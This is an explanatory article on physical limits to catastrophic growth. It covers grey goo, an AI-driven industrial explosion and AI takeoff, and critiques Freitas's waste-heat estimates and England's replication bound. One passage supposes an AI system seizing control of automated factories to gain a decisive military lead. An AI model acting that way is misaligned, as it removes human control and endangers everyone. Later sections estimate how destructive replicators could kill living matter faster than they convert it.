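# Using Thermodynamic and Resource Limits to Bound Catastrophic Growth

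## What a physical limit can say about exponential growth

Several of the catastrophes that people fear from advanced technology depend on something growing very fast. Machines copy themselves, automated factories build more automated factories, or AI systems improve AI systems, until the result is too big for anyone to stop. A small literature tries to bound such growth using physical limits, such as the heat that machines give off, the energy it takes to make a kilogram of metal, the supply of scarce elements, and the least energy a computation can use. These bounds vary a lot in quality and apply to different things. A limit on how big something can get does surprisingly little to limit how quickly it gets there.

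### Three scenarios

Ecophagy, better known as the grey goo scenario, is the consumption of the biosphere by machines that turn it into copies of themselves. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about building machines atom by atom, the engineer Eric Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could out-compete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first attempt to quantify the threat, including the heat such machines would release. Living matter suits self-replicating machines because it supplies both carbon and fuel, while ordinary rock holds almost no usable energy. Freitas thought that machines able to consume all living matter would take long, deliberate effort to build and were very unlikely to arise by accident.

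An industrial explosion is very fast growth of physical production once AI and robots can build more robots and factories without human labour. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, sketches a path from human workers directed by AI to fully robotic factories and finally to nanotechnology. It estimates that the number of robots would at first double about once a year, and later in days or weeks, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also arrives at roughly a year, using US government accounts of what each industry buys from the others and assuming no new technology. The danger is that a country, or an AI system that had taken charge of the factories, could use the output to gain a decisive military lead.

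AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and people disagree widely about its speed. AI Impacts, a project that collects research on AI forecasting, reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's categories, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano prefers to define speed by economic output, and calls takeoff slow if the world economy completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides the process into feedback loops in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, and builds more chips. One growth scenario can also lead to another. For example, the AI analyst Ajeya Cotra expects superhuman AI agents to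 produce molecular nanotechnology or something equally exotic within a year or two of starting work.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes that forecast and says that hardly anyone checks how hard the technologies in question would be to build. Physics is the obvious place to start, since conservation of energy applies to any machine, whoever or whatever designed it. Epoch's main precedent is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space but gunpowder could not, 41 years before a rocket got there. Epoch acknowledges that it selected successful predictions. But people on both sides appeal to physics. Dettmers, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), bases scepticism about human-level AI on "the physical reality of computation", while Binder has used energy calculations to argue that a robot economy could double its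 power supply in weeks. Appealing to physics can't settle the disagreement until someone states which quantity is limited and at what value.

### Doubling times and growth rates

A quantity grows exponentially when its growth at every moment is proportional to its size. If it starts at N₀, then after a time t it has reached

N(t) = N₀ e^(rt),

where r is the continuous growth rate. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by r, or 0.693/r. World energy use has grown at something like r = 0.023 per year, which Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), picks as a convenient round figure because it means a factor of ten per century. The doubling time is 30 years.

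At that pace the continuous rate and the annual percentage are nearly the same number, but they diverge when growth is fast. An economy that doubles every year has r = 0.69 per year and grows by 100% annually. One that doubles every week has r = 36 per year, and after a year it would be about 4.5 million billion times larger. Nothing on Earth can grow that much, so any weekly doubling must stop within months, but how much damage it can do before then is an open question.

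Short doubling times also make head starts matter more. Binder notes that a country two years ahead in an economy that doubles yearly has four times its rival's production. With weekly doubling, a two-week lead gives the same advantage.

### Rate limits, ceilings and estimates

A rate limit caps how fast something can grow at a given moment. If a solar power system must run for ten days to produce the energy needed to build another, a fleet that puts all its energy into building more systems can have a growth rate r of at most 0.1 per day. Its doubling time therefore cannot fall below 6.9 days, even if energy is the only constraint. Some rate limits become stricter as the system grows. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) considers a civilisation that spreads through space and draws power in proportion to the volume it occupies. It cannot expand faster than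 light, so r can be at most 3c/R, where c is the speed of light and R is the radius reached so far. A civilisation that doubles yearly reaches this limit at a radius of 4.3 light years, roughly the distance to the nearest star.

A ceiling limits how large something can become, however slowly it grows. For example, an economy that runs on terrestrial solar power can't use more power than the total sunlight falling on Earth provides.

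Many published figures for maximum growth rates are estimates that don't follow from physical law. Forethought proposes days or weeks as an "upper bound" on how fast robots could ever double, and supports it with animals: fruit fly populations can double in days in optimal conditions, and rat populations in about six weeks. These cases show that a replicator with a brain can double at least that fast, but they don't show that a machine couldn't double faster, as an upper bound requires. Bacteria double in hours, but Forethought excludes them on the reasonable but debatable ground that they are too simple to rebuild an economy. Epoch AI calls this sort of analogy "weak evidence", open to endless argument over which animal is the right comparison. Forethought's figure may still be a good estimate.

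### How little time a ceiling buys

A ceiling C fixes how many doublings remain, and nothing else. The number is log₂(C/N₀). At a constant growth rate, the time to reach the ceiling is

t = k/r, with k = ln(C/N₀).

Nachtrieb and Smith put every limit they study into this form. The growth rate r divides the whole expression, while the size of the ceiling enters only through a logarithm.

World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, or about 19 terawatts (TW, a trillion watts), according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). Nachtrieb and Smith use 633 exajoules a year, or 20 TW. Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, some 8,600 times as much. Energy supply would reach that ceiling after about thirteen doublings, and k is 9.1. A ceiling a thousand times higher would add about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

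| Doubling time | Growth rate r (per year) | Time to use as much energy as the sunlight Earth intercepts | Time to a ceiling 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 0.023 | 390 years | 690 years |
| 1 year | 0.69 | 13 years | 23 years |
| 1 month | 8.3 | 13 months | 23 months |
| 1 week | 36 | 13 weeks | 23 weeks |

Even the entire output of the Sun, about two billion times what Earth intercepts, lies only 44 doublings above present use.

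Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018) calculate in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* that human energy use of about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts would cause 12 °C of warming from heat alone. The growth rate affects only when the world reaches that level, which is around 2370 with growth of 2% a year and around 2120 with 7%.

Because such dates depend on the logarithm of the ceiling, they are less sensitive to errors in the ceiling than to errors in the growth rate, r. Misjudging the ceiling by a factor of two moves the date by one doubling time, while misjudging r by the same factor halves or doubles the entire time to reach the ceiling. Balbi and Lingam (2024) rely on this in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, which models planets with steadily growing energy use. In their model, cutting the heat per unit of energy tenfold would allow 3.3 more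 doublings and would not change their broad conclusions.

All of this assumes a constant r. In practice growth often slows as it nears a ceiling, so k/r is the earliest arrival date if r is the fastest rate available. Growth can also speed up. Forethought expects robots to get cheaper to make as more of them exist, with the growth rate doubling after one to five doublings of the stock. If the rate doubles after every three doublings, Forethought's figure for the economy as a whole, and the first three take a year each, then 13 doublings take 5.7 years and 23 take just under six. Raising the ceiling a thousandfold therefore delays reaching it by only about three months. In this model, no ceiling, however high, could delay that beyond six years without a limit on the growth rate.

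A limit on one quantity, such as energy use, also does not by itself limit another, such as economic output. Murphy argues that a cap on energy must eventually cap the economy too, because efficiency gains run out and people cannot spend an ever-shrinking share of income on food and fuel. Malani, in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, finds the link much less certain. In that paper's models, heat either never constrains economic growth or does so within a few hundred years, depending on which plausible parameters are chosen. In AI, effective compute (computing power times gains in software efficiency) can also grow without more energy. Davidson and colleagues guess that better software alone could multiply it by about 10¹³, which is 43 doublings without a new power station.

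### Heat, radiation and the cost of making things

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. An engine that turns a fraction η of its fuel energy into work releases the remaining 1 − η as heat straight away, and most of the work later becomes heat too, through friction, electrical resistance and braking. A little energy is stored for a while as chemical energy in products or leaves for space as light. Balbi and Lingam treat waste heat as roughly equal to energy use, which is close enough for most purposes.

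A planet can lose that heat only by radiating it away, in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. In the form Balbi and Lingam use, the balance per square metre of surface is

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴.

S is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere, about 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the fraction reflected, about 0.3. The 4 appears because a sphere has four times the area of its shadow. Q is the added waste heat, T is the surface temperature in kelvin and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. The factor τ, which is less than one, stands in for the greenhouse effect.

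For small additions of heat, the formula reduces to ΔT/T ≈ Q/[S(1 − A)]. Human energy use now releases about 0.04 watts per square metre, enough to warm the planet by roughly a hundredth of a degree. Human greenhouse gases add a warming effect of 2.7 watts per square metre. Ten doublings of energy use would raise waste heat to about 40 watts per square metre, and the full formula then gives around 11 °C of warming. The formula is a simplified climate model that omits convection and weather. Balbi and Lingam checked it against detailed simulations of heat from heavily industrialised regions and got 0.36 °C where the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C, so it seems to underestimate warming slightly.

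Q includes only heat that the planet would not otherwise have received. Fossil fuels, fission and fusion add to Q. A solar panel mostly diverts sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway, so it warms the planet only to the extent that it is darker than the surface it covers.

Turning a natural feedstock into a given material also requires a minimum amount of energy, called the Gibbs floor, which follows from the second law of thermodynamics, as Binder explains in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4: Cheap Power* (2026). Real processes use more than this minimum, and engineers call the amount actually used the embodied energy.

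Together, these facts can turn a ceiling on heat into a limit on growth rate. If each kilogram of machinery takes e joules to build, a mass M growing at rate r needs at least e·r·M watts for construction. If power cannot exceed P, whether because the planet would overheat or because supply runs out, r cannot exceed P/(eM). This limit hardly matters while M is small, but it halves each time M doubles. Once the limit takes effect, the mass can grow by at most P/e kilograms per second, so its growth is no longer exponential.

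### Valid limits and tight limits

A limit is valid if nothing that satisfies its premises can exceed it, so the premises need as much attention as the number. The sunlight ceiling is valid for an economy powered by sunlight that reaches Earth, but it does not apply to one that runs on fusion or collects power in orbit. Similarly, the Landauer limit, the least heat released when a computer erases one bit of information, holds for every machine that erases bits. It does not apply to reversible computing, a still largely theoretical way of calculating without erasure.

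A physical limit is tight if growth can come close to it, and loose if something else will stop growth long before. Murphy's examples of tight limits include electric motors, which already turn 80–90% of their input into motion, and LEDs, the best of which are within a factor of three of the most light a watt can yield. Neither has room for another tenfold gain. The Landauer limit looks loose by comparison. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chips would have to become about three million times more energy-efficient to reach it, and that current ways of making them allow an improvement of only about 200 times. A forecast in which chips reach the Landauer limit is consistent with physics, but it assumes a technology that nobody has yet shown how to build.

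## Waste heat as a limit on machines that consume the biosphere

Ecophagy would release heat, and enough machines working at once would warm the whole planet. Freitas considered this heat a tighter limit on the speed of ecophagy than the time the machines would need to spread. His best-known estimate is that machines of a foreseeable design would need 20 months to consume the biosphere if they warmed the Earth by no more than 4 °C. The calculation is short, but several of its inputs are wrong or debatable, and most of the corrections shorten the time.

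### Freitas's calculation

Freitas starts from an estimate that living things contain 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg of carbon. Carbon makes up about 23% of living matter by weight, so the total biomass is about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg. Following Drexler, Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of machinery from this biomass releases 100 million joules of heat. Converting all of it would therefore release about 5 × 10²³ joules.

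The Earth has to radiate this heat to space. If the surface may not get hotter than a temperature T, the machines can release at most

P = 4πR²εσT⁴ − P_sun

watts. R is the Earth's radius, ε is the surface's emissivity (how well it radiates, which Freitas sets at 0.97, the value for carbon black), σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and P_sun is the 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that the Earth intercepts. With no machines, the formula gives a surface temperature of 281 K, or 8 °C. Letting that rise by 4 °C makes room for about 10¹⁶ watts, some 500 times what humanity uses now. At that power, releasing 5 × 10²³ joules takes 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or 19 months, which Freitas rounds to 20.

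The formula leaves out the sunlight that the Earth reflects and the greenhouse effect, two omissions that roughly cancel at today's temperatures. Balbi and Lingam's version of the balance includes both and allows only about 7 × 10¹⁵ watts for the same warming, which lengthens the time from 19 months to 28. Freitas expected a realistic emissivity to add about 40% to the times, so this simplification matters little.

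Freitas repeated the sum for other temperatures and other amounts of heat per kilogram. Converted from seconds, some of the results for the last doubling are:

| Highest surface temperature | Warming | 0.1 MJ per kg built | 1 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 100 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K | 4 °C | 14 hours | 6 days | 2 months | 19 months |
| 300 K | 19 °C | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
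| 373 K (water boils) | 92 °C | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 500 K (wood can ignite) | 219 °C | 5 minutes | 50 minutes | 8 hours | 3.5 days |

Waste heat doesn't slow the machines while there are few of them. Freitas's worked example has a replication time of 100 seconds, so r is 0.01 per second and the population doubles every 69 seconds. Each kilogram of machinery then gives off a million watts while it copies itself. A temperature cap of 300 K allows a total of 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, which the machines reach when they weigh about 5 × 10¹⁰ kg, or 0.001% of the biomass. Starting from a single machine, and ignoring the time needed to spread, they would reach that mass in under two hours.

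After that the total power is fixed, so the machines can add only about 500 million kg per second, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Because of this rate limit, P/(eM), Freitas estimates that the last 17 or so doublings take about seven months, while the first 95 take two hours.

Waste heat limits how fast the machines can grow but not their final mass, because a finished machine that stops working gives off no heat. It does limit the mass of machines that can keep running. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas (1999) took 10¹⁵ watts as a fairly liberal estimate of the extra heat the Earth could tolerate. Around 10¹¹ kg of active nanorobots, or 10 kg for each of ten billion people, would produce that much.

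### How much heat the machines would release

Freitas describes the last doubling as the conversion of the remaining half of the biosphere, but the times in the table are correct only if that doubling releases 5 × 10²³ joules, the heat from building the whole 5 × 10¹⁵ kg. At fixed power, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so all the doublings together take twice as long as the last one. Freitas therefore doubled the 10⁷ seconds in the table to get seven months. But those 10⁷ seconds already cover the whole biomass, so the heat-limited phase at 300 K should last a little under four months. Freitas did not double the 20-month figure, so it needs no such correction.

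The amount of carbon available makes a bigger difference. Machines built mostly of carbon can't weigh much more than the carbon they consume, and Freitas puts their maximum mass at 23% of the biomass. Drexler's 100 MJ is the heat per kilogram of finished product, so on Freitas's own figures the total heat should be about 1.2 × 10²³ joules, less than a quarter of the amount on which the table is based.

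The biomass estimate is also out of date. In *The biomass distribution on Earth*, Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) combined hundreds of studies into a census of all living things and found about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, half Freitas's figure and uncertain by a factor of 1.7. About 15% of the total lies deep underground, mostly in slow-living microbes that would be hard for surface machines to reach. The environmental magazine Ensia (2019) reported that the census team had since suggested a total nearer 500 billion tonnes. The figure changes slowly. Living matter on land gained only about 2 billion tonnes of carbon, give or take 7 billion, between 1992 and 2019, according to LSCE's *Living biomass makes little contribution to increasing the terrestrial carbon sink*. In *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020) put the total mass of all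 life at 2.2 × 10¹⁵ kg, half of it water.

Only the dry half of the biomass burns. Freitas uses 19 MJ/kg, the value for wood, which gives about 2 × 10²² joules for 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg of dry matter. Machines powered by biomass alone could not give off more heat than this, however inefficient they were. If replication used 100 MJ/kg, they would run out of fuel after using less than 40% of the carbon. Freitas suspected that chemical energy alone might not be enough to consume the whole biosphere. Sunlight could power the rest but, as with solar panels, would add little heat.

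| Source of the heat | Total heat (joules) | Shortest time with 4 °C of warming | Shortest time with 19 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas's table: 5 × 10¹⁵ kg of machines at 100 MJ/kg | 5 × 10²³ | 19 months | 4 months |
| Freitas's biomass, with machine mass limited by carbon | 1.2 × 10²³ | 4 months | 26 days |
| Carbon in the 2018 census, at 100 MJ/kg | 5.5 × 10²² | 2 months | 12 days |
| Burning all of today's dry biomass | 2 × 10²² | 24 days | 5 days |

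So 20 months shrinks to two months or less, even if Drexler's 100 MJ/kg is right.

### Where the heat would go

All of these times also assume that the Earth's surface reaches its final temperature at once. Warming takes time because air, soil and water have to absorb the heat first. If the atmosphere absorbed all of Freitas's 5 × 10²³ joules, it would warm by about 100 °C. The same heat would warm the top 100 metres of the ocean by only about 3 °C, or the whole ocean by less than 0.1 °C. If the upper ocean could absorb the heat as fast as the machines produced it, they could release all of it at once and stay under Freitas's 4 °C cap.

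The real Earth has recently absorbed a comparable amount of heat. According to *Heat stored in the Earth system 1960–2020* by von Schuckmann, Minière and colleagues (2023), it gained about 3.8 × 10²³ joules between 1971 and 2020, of which the ocean took 89%, land 6%, ice 4% and the atmosphere 1%. But machines releasing 10¹⁶ watts would add heat about 40 times faster, and they would release nearly all of it on land, where almost all the accessible biomass is. Much less of the heat would therefore reach the sea in time, but because some would, assuming instant equilibrium makes the limit look stricter than it is.

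The error is largest for the shortest times in Freitas's table. At 0.1 MJ/kg, converting even 5 × 10¹⁵ kg releases only 5 × 10²⁰ joules, enough to warm the atmosphere by a tenth of a degree. Machines that efficient could not warm the air by 4 °C however fast they worked, yet the table gives 14 hours as the shortest time that keeps warming below 4 °C. Even an atmosphere that exchanged no heat with the ground or sea would need more than three weeks to get two-thirds of the way to a new equilibrium temperature. The planet's heat balance therefore does not impose the limits that the table gives in hours and minutes.

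Freitas ignored the ocean because the heat would not easily escape from the machines. The paper estimates that burning all the biomass would release about 10²³ joules. Spread evenly through the oceans and the top kilometre of land, this heat would warm them by about 0.01 °C. If all the heat stayed in the biomass and the machines, it would warm them by about 5,000 °C.

Freitas also calculated how quickly heat could pass through a centimetre of still air, like the layer around vegetation. The temperature difference across that layer would have to be about 7,000 °C if the biosphere were consumed in 10,000 seconds, but only about 4 °C if it took six months. Freitas called these estimates crude and noted that air that hot would not stay still.

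The 5,000 °C figure applies to a perfectly insulated biosphere. Real vegetation loses heat through moving air and evaporating water, so leaves can absorb several hundred watts of sunlight per square metre and usually stay within a few degrees of the surrounding air. Burning all of today's biomass over a month would add only about 50 watts per square metre of land. Burning it in a day would add about 1,600, which is more than the noon sun delivers, and several times that in forests. Local overheating would therefore probably slow the machines, but only if they tried to finish within days.

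### Hotter machines, moved heat and partial destruction

The paper drew objections within weeks, the first from the programmer Hal Finney on a mailing list of technology enthusiasts. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, called the 20-month scenario absurd because only machines built to consume the biosphere undetected would limit warming to 4 °C. Robert Bradbury, who had commented on drafts of the paper, agreed. Bradbury (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, replied that the paper was meant to set general limits and that machines not built to avoid detection needed a separate study.

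If the machines don't need stealth, the relevant cap is the highest temperature that they and their food can withstand. Freitas lists several candidates. Water boils at 373 K, glucose caramelises at 433 K, wood and paper can ignite at about 500 K, and diamond burns in air somewhere above 870 K. The machines can release seven times as much heat under a cap of 373 K as under a cap of 300 K, and 30 times as much under a cap of 500 K.

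Boiling need not stop the machines either. McCluskey (2000), in *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, suggested that they could first do any chemistry that needs liquid water, then switch to other methods as their surroundings heated up. McCluskey did not expect this to change Freitas's results much.

Heat makes very small machines less reliable. Freitas cites a force sensor 10 nanometres across that gives a false reading 0.2% of the time at 300 K, 3% at 500 K and 16% at 1,000 K. *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship"*, a later research proposal by Freitas, raises the possibility that diamond-building machines could not copy themselves even at room temperature. Simulations had suggested that the key reactions are very reliable at about 80 K, but that at 300 K competing reactions might misplace atoms, and a microscopic machine could not repair the damage. If such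 machines cannot copy themselves at room temperature, they could not consume the biosphere at any speed. The evidence was preliminary, and Freitas was asking for $30,000 to study the question. Machines built by some other chemistry might still be able to copy themselves at room temperature, as bacteria do.

The next day, Finney posted a faster scenario, in which someone scatters billions of machines around the world before they begin to multiply. He estimated that they would go from warming the planet by 4 °C to boiling it in six or seven doublings, "a matter of minutes". By Freitas's formula, the power would have to rise about 37-fold, which takes closer to five doublings. The power could rise that much in six minutes, but the temperature would rise much more slowly. At the power needed for boiling, the atmosphere would warm by about 6 °C a day, and would take two weeks to reach 100 °C even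 if it lost no heat. The machines themselves would overheat much sooner if they kept doubling.

McCluskey proposed that the machines could carry waste heat from the edge of a growing colony to areas they had already stripped, but did not work out the effect. This would reduce local overheating without changing the planet's total heat. In *Nanomedicine*, Freitas had dismissed orbiting sunshades and planet-sized heat pumps, partly because they would wreck the climate or photosynthesis, but machines consuming the biosphere would have no reason to avoid that.

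The 2000 paper also mentions that a large population of machines could change how much sunlight the Earth reflects, but objects that the work of doing so would produce more heat. That work might be small. In Balbi and Lingam's energy balance, the heat that causes 4 °C of warming equals about 4% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, so raising the planet's reflectivity from 30% to 34% would cancel it. Pale machines or residue might do that by accident, though dark ones would make the warming worse.

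McCluskey's best objection is that the machines don't have to convert the whole biosphere into new machines to destroy it. They could convert a tenth of the living matter they reached, cut up the rest and store it in a "stomach" to process later. The result for people would be the same as total conversion but would come about ten times sooner. McCluskey argued that any limit based on waste heat should be calculated from the least energy needed to disable living matter.

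Waste heat limits how fast machines could replace the biosphere but hardly limits how fast they could kill it, because building enough machines to kill it might take little energy. Elsewhere in his paper, Freitas calculates that a swarm of machines weighing 0.06% as much as a human victim could drill through the body and destroy a tenth of its tissue in one second. A swarm in the same proportion to all life on Earth would weigh about 1.3 × 10¹² kg. Building it at 100 MJ/kg would release enough heat to warm the atmosphere by about 0.03 °C. Wood is tougher than flesh, so this is only a rough guide, but even if the real figure were a hundred times higher, the warming would stay under 3 °C.

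### The heat released per kilogram

Where heat limits the speed, the time required is proportional to the heat released per kilogram built, which is the least certain number in the calculation. Drexler gave two estimates in *Nanosystems* that differ by a factor of a thousand. According to *Nanomedicine*, irreversible methods in systems not designed to save energy would waste about 1,000 zeptojoules (zJ, 10⁻²¹ joules) per atom, or 100 MJ/kg. If every step were reliable and nearly reversible, the waste might fall to about 1 zJ per atom, or 0.1 MJ/kg.

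The higher estimate is roughly the heat a machine would release if it wasted one bond's worth of energy for every chemical bond it made. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) calculates this for carbon as 1,112 zJ per atom, or 56 MJ/kg. The lower estimate is less than the energy of an atom's random thermal motion at room temperature, which is around 4 zJ. Nobody had a design that came close to the lower estimate, and Freitas wrote that Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, considered essentially all proposals at the time quite wasteful.

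No law of physics requires 100 MJ/kg. Glucose holds 16 MJ/kg and is 40% carbon, so it contains about 40 MJ per kilogram of carbon, while diamond contains about 33. Turning sugar into diamond and water therefore releases about 7 MJ per kilogram of diamond and requires no net input of Gibbs free energy. For machines that consume sugar, 0.1 MJ/kg also looks optimistic, because the 7 MJ must eventually come out as heat unless the machines store it in something else.

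Freitas reports an intermediate example from Drexler. Burning hydrocarbons in a controlled way to make diamond-like parts yields about 15 MJ/kg of usable energy. The mills, rotors and computers waste 3 MJ of that, leaving 12 MJ for other work. Joining the finished parts into larger structures then takes around 13 MJ/kg.

Another reason Finney thought 100 MJ/kg was the wrong choice was that machines meant to stay cool enough to escape notice would be designed to waste little energy, whereas Drexler's figure describes designs where nobody had tried to limit waste. Finney pointed out that at 10 MJ/kg, seven months becomes about three weeks. Finney also found it odd to assume that advanced machines would be less efficient than plants, for which Freitas gives 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon. In *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed.

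The comparison with plants, which Freitas made first, is a mistake. The 38 MJ comes from dividing the power of the world's photosynthesis, 1.4 × 10¹⁴ watts, by the carbon that plants take up. A footnote in *Nanomedicine* derives that power from the energy needed to turn carbon dioxide into plant matter, so the 38 MJ measures the energy plants store and excludes the heat they give off. That heat is much larger, because plants store only a small fraction of the sunlight they absorb.

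Bacteria are a better comparison. Freitas and Merkle estimate that *E. coli* uses about 48 MJ of glucose to make a kilogram of new cells. Some of this energy stays in the cells, so they must release less than that as heat. Finney was right that living things can stay below 100 MJ/kg, though plants were the wrong example. Freitas and Merkle's design for a first molecular assembler would be far less efficient.

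| Process | Energy per kilogram (MJ) | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly reversible manufacturing (Drexler) | 0.1 | Waste heat, theoretical |
| Making diamond-like parts from hydrocarbons (Drexler) | 3 | Losses in the machinery only |
| Photosynthesis | 38, per kg of carbon | Energy stored, not heat |
| *E. coli* growing on glucose | 48 | Total energy in the food |
| Irreversible manufacturing (Drexler) | 100 | Waste heat, rough estimate |
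| Freitas and Merkle's assembler | 3,800–15,000 | Total energy supplied |

Bradbury defended the higher figure by arguing that early machines would be less efficient than living things, which have had billions of years to improve, and that efficient machines would have to be slow. Cells move most molecules by diffusion, which produces little heat but takes time, and Bradbury knew of no evidence that anything could be both efficient and fast. In another post, Bradbury argued that machines much more efficient than plants would have to run more slowly than plants.

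The first point is plausible but only covers early machines. Speed does trade off against heat, since nearly reversible machinery wastes less energy the slower it runs. But *E. coli* uses less than half of Drexler's 100 MJ/kg and can still double in under an hour.

Slower replication would also delay the machines less than Bradbury's argument suggests. Suppose that slowing them about a thousandfold, from a replication time of 100 seconds to one of a day, also cut their waste heat a thousandfold, to 0.1 MJ/kg. Leaving aside the time needed to spread, a single machine and its copies could use up all the carbon in the 2018 census in about 75 days. At their peak they would release enough heat to warm the Earth by roughly 0.3 °C. Fast machines wasting 100 MJ/kg would need about two months to convert the same carbon if they limited warming to 4 °C.

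## How fast a replicator can copy itself and spread

Waste heat limits only replicators that are both numerous and wasteful. An efficient replicator still needs time to copy itself, and the copies need time to reach fresh material. A formula published by the physicist Jeremy England in 2013 restricts copying speed very little, although it seemed to give a thermodynamic minimum for the copying time. The more important limits come from chemistry, machinery and distance.

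### England's link between heat and growth

*Statistical physics of self-replication* (England, 2013) starts from the fact that replication hardly ever runs backwards. One bacterium readily becomes two, but nobody sees one of the two turn back into sugar and oxygen. At the level of atoms every process can run in reverse, but if a process releases heat Q, the forward path is e^(Q/kT) times more likely than its exact reverse, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. England averaged this relation over all the paths that lead from one replicator to two.

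Suppose that each replicator copies itself at a rate g and falls apart into its original ingredients at a rate δ. England's bound is then

q/kT + Δs ≥ ln(g/δ),

where q is the heat released per copy and Δs is the change in entropy when ingredients become a replicator, in units of k. Rearranged, it gives a maximum growth rate:

g_max − δ = δ(e^(q/kT + Δs) − 1).

A replicator can therefore grow faster if it releases more heat per copy or if it is less durable. England's simplest example is an RNA molecule that copies itself in an hour by joining two pieces together. The joint lasts about four years in water, so each copy must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and measurements suggest it releases about 10. The same joint in DNA lasts about 30 million years, so a DNA version would have to release 16 kilocalories per mole to copy itself as quickly, which is more than the reaction supplies.

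The minimum heat is harder to calculate for a whole bacterium, because nobody can measure how often a cell reverts to the nutrients it grew from. England reasoned that this must be less likely than every peptide bond in the cell, which join amino acids into proteins, breaking by chance. *E. coli* has about 1.6 billion of these bonds, and each lasts around 600 years. For a cell that divides every 20 minutes, the minimum is about 42kT of heat per bond. Real cells release about 220kT per bond, less than six times as much. *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England 2012), a preprint of the same work, put the ratio below three, using a simpler model of how the cell would fall apart.

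Real cells release only six times the minimum heat, but they could divide much faster without reaching England's limit, because the minimum rises only logarithmically with speed. By England's formula, if a bacterium divided every second instead of every 20 minutes, the minimum would rise by only about a third, to a quarter of what real cells release. England notes that this limit might allow *E. coli* to grow dramatically faster on the same heat, and that the speed of its chemical reactions probably restricts it far more.

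### Kolchinsky's objection

In *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, Artemy Kolchinsky (2024) argues that the formula does not relate growth to decay. A replicator cannot both copy itself and turn back into its ingredients at fixed rates per head.

To see why, suppose a molecule X copies itself from an ingredient A. An existing X can turn A into a second X, and in the reverse reaction one X turns another back into A. X might also decay into A on its own, and the reverse of that is A turning into X with no parent present. Both routes convert the same ingredient into the same product, so thermodynamics requires the ratio of the rate of copying to the rate of its reverse to equal the ratio for spontaneous formation and decay. If most copies that revert do so on their own, most new ones must also form on their own, and X is not really replicating. If most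 revert through the reverse of copying, each needs another X, so the total rate rises with the square of the population and δ is not a fixed rate per molecule.

Real replicators avoid the contradiction by decaying into something other than what they were made from. A dead bacterium leaves debris, not the sugar and oxygen it consumed. Growth and death are then separate processes, and no general law ties the rate of one to the heat released by the other. England used ordinary decay as a stand-in for exact reversal, assuming that exact reversal must be even rarer. This assumption can fail for RNA, because when the by-product of copying is concentrated enough, the reverse reaction can remove a nucleotide (one unit of the chain) in about a minute, while England assumed that ordinary decay takes four years.

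Kolchinsky also applied the formula using *E. coli*'s actual death rate, about 5 × 10⁻⁴ per generation. The minimum heat for a new cell then falls to 7.6kT. That is less than a cell gets from one molecule of ATP, its basic unit of fuel, and about 50 billion times less than England's estimate of what the cell dissipates.

The general inequality behind England's formula still holds. When one replicator becomes two, the dissipation must be at least the logarithm of the ratio of that change's probability to that of its exact reverse. England's figure for *E. coli* needs only this inequality and the assumption that a cell is less likely to revert to food than to have all its peptide bonds break. Kolchinsky considers that assumption open to debate. Even if the figure is right, it is only a minimum amount of heat per copy. A replicator could release that heat in a second or in a year, so thermodynamics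 sets no useful minimum replication time.

### How long assembly takes

A replicator's machinery sets a minimum time for copying. If the replicator contains a device that builds things, that device must at some point build another like itself. The time this takes is at least the number of parts in the device divided by the number it can add per second.

In a cell, ribosomes make proteins by joining amino acids one at a time. A ribosome's own proteins contain about 7,400 amino acids, and it adds about 15 a second, so it needs about 500 seconds, or eight minutes, to make the proteins for another ribosome. This estimate comes from *Physical limits of cells and proteomes* (Dill, Ghosh and Schmit, 2011). BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements, lists it as accurate to within a factor of two or three in the entry *Rule of thumb for fastest theoretical replication time*.

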